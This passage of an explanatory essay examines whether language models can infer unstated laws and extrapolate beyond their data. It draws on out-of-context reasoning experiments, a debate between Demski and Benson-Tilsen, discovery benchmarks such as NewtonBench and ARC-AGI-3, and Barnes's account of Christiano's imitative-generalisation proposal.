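| Parity | Whether sums of hidden zeros and ones are odd or even | GPT-3.5 gave the correct hidden values a probability of 80% on average |

The functions come closest to laws. The inputs ran from −99 to 98, but a definition such as $x+14$ also gives the output for 5,000. To check that the models weren't relying on common textbook examples, the researchers tried larger constants, and the models still did well on functions like $x+883$. The models were much weaker at applying one learned function to the output of another, beating the baseline by only 6%, even though training had included such combinations of other functions.

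GPT-3.5 did worse when up to 200 of the clues were in its prompt instead of its training data. This suggests that the models worked out the hidden facts during training rather than when they answered. But when the unknown city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 identified it as Istanbul, even after the researchers added distances to nearby Turkish cities. The researchers then limited the main experiment to very well-known cities, so the 56% doesn't measure how often a model would identify a less famous city.

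*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) groups these findings with the result that models trained to behave in a certain way can describe that behaviour when asked. In both cases, a model puts into words a pattern that isn't stated in any single training example.

### Induction, or a new name for an old concept?

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), Abram Demski and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who both write about AI risk, debated how soon AI could surpass people at nearly everything. They disagreed over what these experiments show, which matters to that question because science needs concepts that nobody has written down yet.

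Demski imagines two limits for language models. The lower one is everything that follows from combining what people already know, which he calls the deductive closure of human knowledge. The inductive closure is higher because it also includes whatever can be inferred from patterns in that knowledge, then everything that follows from those additions, and so on. He takes *Connecting the Dots* as evidence that models have a little of the ability needed to reach the higher limit, and he expects them to get better at it.

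Benson-Tilsen thinks the experiments only show that a model can "hook up some already existing mental elements to a designator". Children, he says, form the concept of a chair largely by themselves and only later attach the word to it. A model that matches City 50337 to Paris has attached a name to a concept, but he thinks forming the concept is the part that matters. Demski replied that critics can always define creativity as whatever machines can't do yet.

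The results support Benson-Tilsen's description of the cities task. GPT-3.5 already had a concept of Paris and only had to link the new name to it, and its mistake about Ankara shows how strongly it was biased towards famous cities. The description fits the other tasks less well. The mixture-of-functions task gave the model no name to link to a concept. The function $x+883$ as a whole may well have been new to the model, although addition and the number 883 were not.

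How hard a law is to find depends largely on whether it can be built from concepts the learner already has. Once someone has recorded speed and acceleration, the squared-drag law needs only multiplication and subtraction, so a learner could find it without inventing anything. But somebody had to invent free energy, the quantity that predicts when water freezes. *Connecting the Dots* contains no task that requires inventing a quantity, so it can't show whether a language model could invent one.

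#### Does scale close the gap?

Demski agreed that the models of 2025 extrapolated poorly but doubted that this was a basic limit of the method. He noted that larger models generally learn more from the same data. He also cited the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train language models on about as much text as a person encounters. With changes to the design and repeated passes through the data, these models had reached the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019. He argued that if poor generalisation comes from inefficient learning, developers could reduce it with larger models and better training.

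Benson-Tilsen answered that GPT-2 is much worse than current models, so the example shows little. His main argument was that language models improved quickly because they learned from what people had written, and that they have now used most of it. Mathematicians publish their proofs but rarely the failed attempts and half-formed ideas that led to them, so a model can't easily learn how to make discoveries from their papers. He compared extrapolating the trend to expecting that carriages with ever more horses will one day pull skyscrapers. Vehicles did become much more powerful, but only after people invented engines to replace horses.

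Treutlein and colleagues have some direct evidence on scale. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both. On three of them, it was no better at the training task, so its advantage there came from drawing further conclusions from what it had learned. The researchers warn that the two models may differ in more than size. In video models, increasing the scale helped with new combinations of objects but not with unfamiliar speeds.

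Demski also argued that models don't need much creativity to speed up AI research, because they could combine and test ideas that people have already had. By the end of the exchange, he had lowered his probability of an "intelligence explosion" before 2030 from about 50% to 30%.

### Working from a stated law

A language model can also predict an outcome without inferring the law from data, because the law may appear in its training text or prompt. Suppose the fishing records list only healthy stocks, with catches up to 0.24, and someone asks what happens at 0.26. A model given the equation for the stock, growth of $x(1-x)$ minus the catch, can write a short simulation. If the stock starts at 0.6, growth is 0.24 and the catch is 0.26, so the stock falls at a rate of 0.02. The program lowers the stock slightly, calculates the new rate and repeats. The stock reaches zero after about 21.6 units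 of time. The model can predict this collapse even if neither the records nor its training data contained one of this kind.

The program extrapolates by applying the same formula at every catch. The language model only has to turn an equation into code, a task with many examples in its training text. It can therefore produce a correct prediction for a regime without examples by doing a familiar task, whereas the networks trained only on pairs had to extend a fitted function to that regime.

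Models can also act on a stated rule without running a program. Treutlein and colleagues describe an experiment by Berglund and colleagues, who trained language models on statements about fictional chatbots, such as "Pangolin AI responds in German". The models then behaved as the statements described, though they had seen no examples of that behaviour.

This route can also fail. The stated law may be wrong for the new regime, as the vacuum law is for a long fall through air, and the simulation would then reproduce the error exactly. The model must also choose the right law and translate it correctly. Lazić and colleagues cite tests from 2024 in which language models did worse on reasoning problems after researchers changed names and numbers or added irrelevant details. Demski expected that writing and running code would let models overcome some of their limits, but he noted that deciding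 what code to write in a complicated situation can be nearly as hard as solving the original problem.

Someone also has to find the law first. A model that outputs the inverse-square law when given orbital data may have inferred it from those data or only reproduced it from its training data.

### Laws that no textbook contains

Researchers can test whether a model has inferred a law or remembered it by changing the law, so that the remembered version gives wrong answers. NewtonBench, a 2025 benchmark, alters the mathematical form of known laws of physics, and a language model has to find the new law by choosing experiments and observing the results in a simulation. The leading models of 2025 had some success, but did much worse when the simulated system was more complex or the measurements were noisy.

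*Learning to grok* (2024) applies the same idea to clock arithmetic. Every rule has the form

$$z=ax+by \pmod p$$

and each choice of $a$ and $b$ gives a different one. A transformer receives worked examples of one rule in its prompt and has to continue. A new pair of inputs under a familiar rule tests whether it can fill in missing cells, as in the addition table. A rule that was absent from training tests whether it can work out new values of $a$ and $b$ from the examples. Lazić and colleagues summarise the result: models moved from the first ability to the second as the number of rules in training grew. Even then, the new rules shared the form of the old ones, so the transformers had to identify two numbers, not discover a new kind of relation.

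#### Puzzles and proofs in 2026

Newer systems have made rapid progress on puzzles designed to be unfamiliar. In ARC-AGI-3, a player receives no instructions and must work out the rules of small interactive worlds by trying things. The best AI score was about 0.5% when the benchmark appeared in March 2026. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that used features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context.

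These scores are hard to reconcile with the view that language models can only repeat rules they have read. But the player in ARC-AGI-3 can test a guess immediately and collect the missing observations, whereas a model trained on data from healthy fish stocks can't cause a collapse. The puzzles also have exact rules and no measurement noise. A high score therefore shows that a system can find a rule through experiments, but is weaker evidence of whether it would find the right one in a fixed set of records.

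The results in mathematics are also impressive, but they concern a different ability, deduction. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, many with proofs written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI cautioned that results without such proofs could contain errors. A proof derives what follows from stated assumptions, so these manuscripts are evidence that AI can reach further into what Demski calls the deductive closure. But no proof can establish that drag grows with the square of a ball's speed, because that depends on how air behaves.

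The manuscripts also make Demski's complaint in the 2025 exchange, that models' proofs of new theorems usually hid a basic logical error, look dated. Benson-Tilsen had predicted more specifically that language models probably wouldn't invent many concepts in the next few years that mathematicians find as interesting as their own. Counting manuscripts doesn't test this prediction, since a new theorem can be proved entirely with existing concepts.

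### Choosing an explanation before predicting

A language model could in principle combine the two routes by finding an explanation that fits the data and then predicting from the explanation. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a method of this kind called learning the prior. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (Barnes, 2021) explains a simplified version with an example about dogs.

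Suppose that every husky in a set of labelled photographs stands on snow, while some of the huskies in a new, unlabelled set stand on grass. A network could fit the first set by learning that a white lower half means "husky". People would find that rule absurd, even if they had never seen a husky, and would prefer a description such as "a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf". The method uses this human preference in four steps:

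1. People judge how plausible various explanations are, and how likely each label would be if a given explanation were true. Models learn to imitate both kinds of judgement, because there are far too many for people to make themselves.
2. A search finds the explanation that best combines plausibility with a good fit to the labelled data.
3. People use that explanation to label a sample of the new photographs.
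4. A network learns to imitate those labels and applies them to the remaining new photographs.

With $z$ for an explanation, $D$ for the labelled data and $P_H$ for human judgements of probability, the search looks for

$$z^*=\arg\max_z\Big[\log P_H(z)+\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\log P_H(y\mid x,z)\Big]$$

In the last step, the network trains on photographs from the new set, so it needs only joint-distribution generalisation. People make the move from snow to grass by applying the explanation. The method needs inputs from the new regime, as CERA did for a warmer climate, but it doesn't need correct labels for them.

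The same formula would apply to the choice between the two temperature functions that agree on every Swiss town. The sum is the same for both, so their scores differ only in the first term. If people consider the straight line 100,000 times more plausible than the sudden jump to 40 degrees, its score is 11.5 higher. Symbolic regression also selects an explicit formula, but it favors short ones, whereas this method would use everything people believe about how the world works.

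Barnes calls it a research proposal rather than an algorithm, and the main difficulty is how to write the explanation down. Searching through long texts is hard because there is no gradient to follow. Some knowledge, such as what a network has learned about images or how proteins fold, may not fit into words at a reasonable length. A full explanation could also be too long for anyone to read, so people would need other AI systems to help them find and use the relevant parts.

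The explanation could instead be a neural network with notes on what its parts do. Barnes points out that someone could label a part that detects snow as a husky detector, and the network and its notes would fit the training photographs perfectly. To catch the mistake, people would have to notice that the part responds to white ground and ignores ears and fur. They would need to understand the network's internals in detail, which took considerable manual work even for a one-layer transformer that adds numbers.

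In Christiano's method, an explanation scores well only if people who rely on it would predict the known labels correctly. An alternative that might seem simpler is to have a model explain its own predictions and to penalise explanations that sound suspicious, but Barnes objects that nothing would force those explanations to match the model's actual reasoning.

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, doubted in a comment that human judgements of plausibility are good enough. He wrote that people are bad at assigning probabilities even to fairly simple statements, which is the main reason they need science, and that judging a long explanation with many interdependent claims is harder still. Barnes replied that people would only have to compare explanations, with AI assistance, and that science also needs prior judgements, since infinitely many theories fit any set of data.

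Her reply is right about science, but it doesn't remove the risk. Human judgement matters most where the data can't decide, so a wrong belief would do the most harm there. For centuries, educated people believed that heavier bodies fall faster in proportion to their weight. If they had applied this method to the fall times of a single ball, they could have chosen an explanation that fitted every drop but was badly wrong about a ball ten times as heavy.
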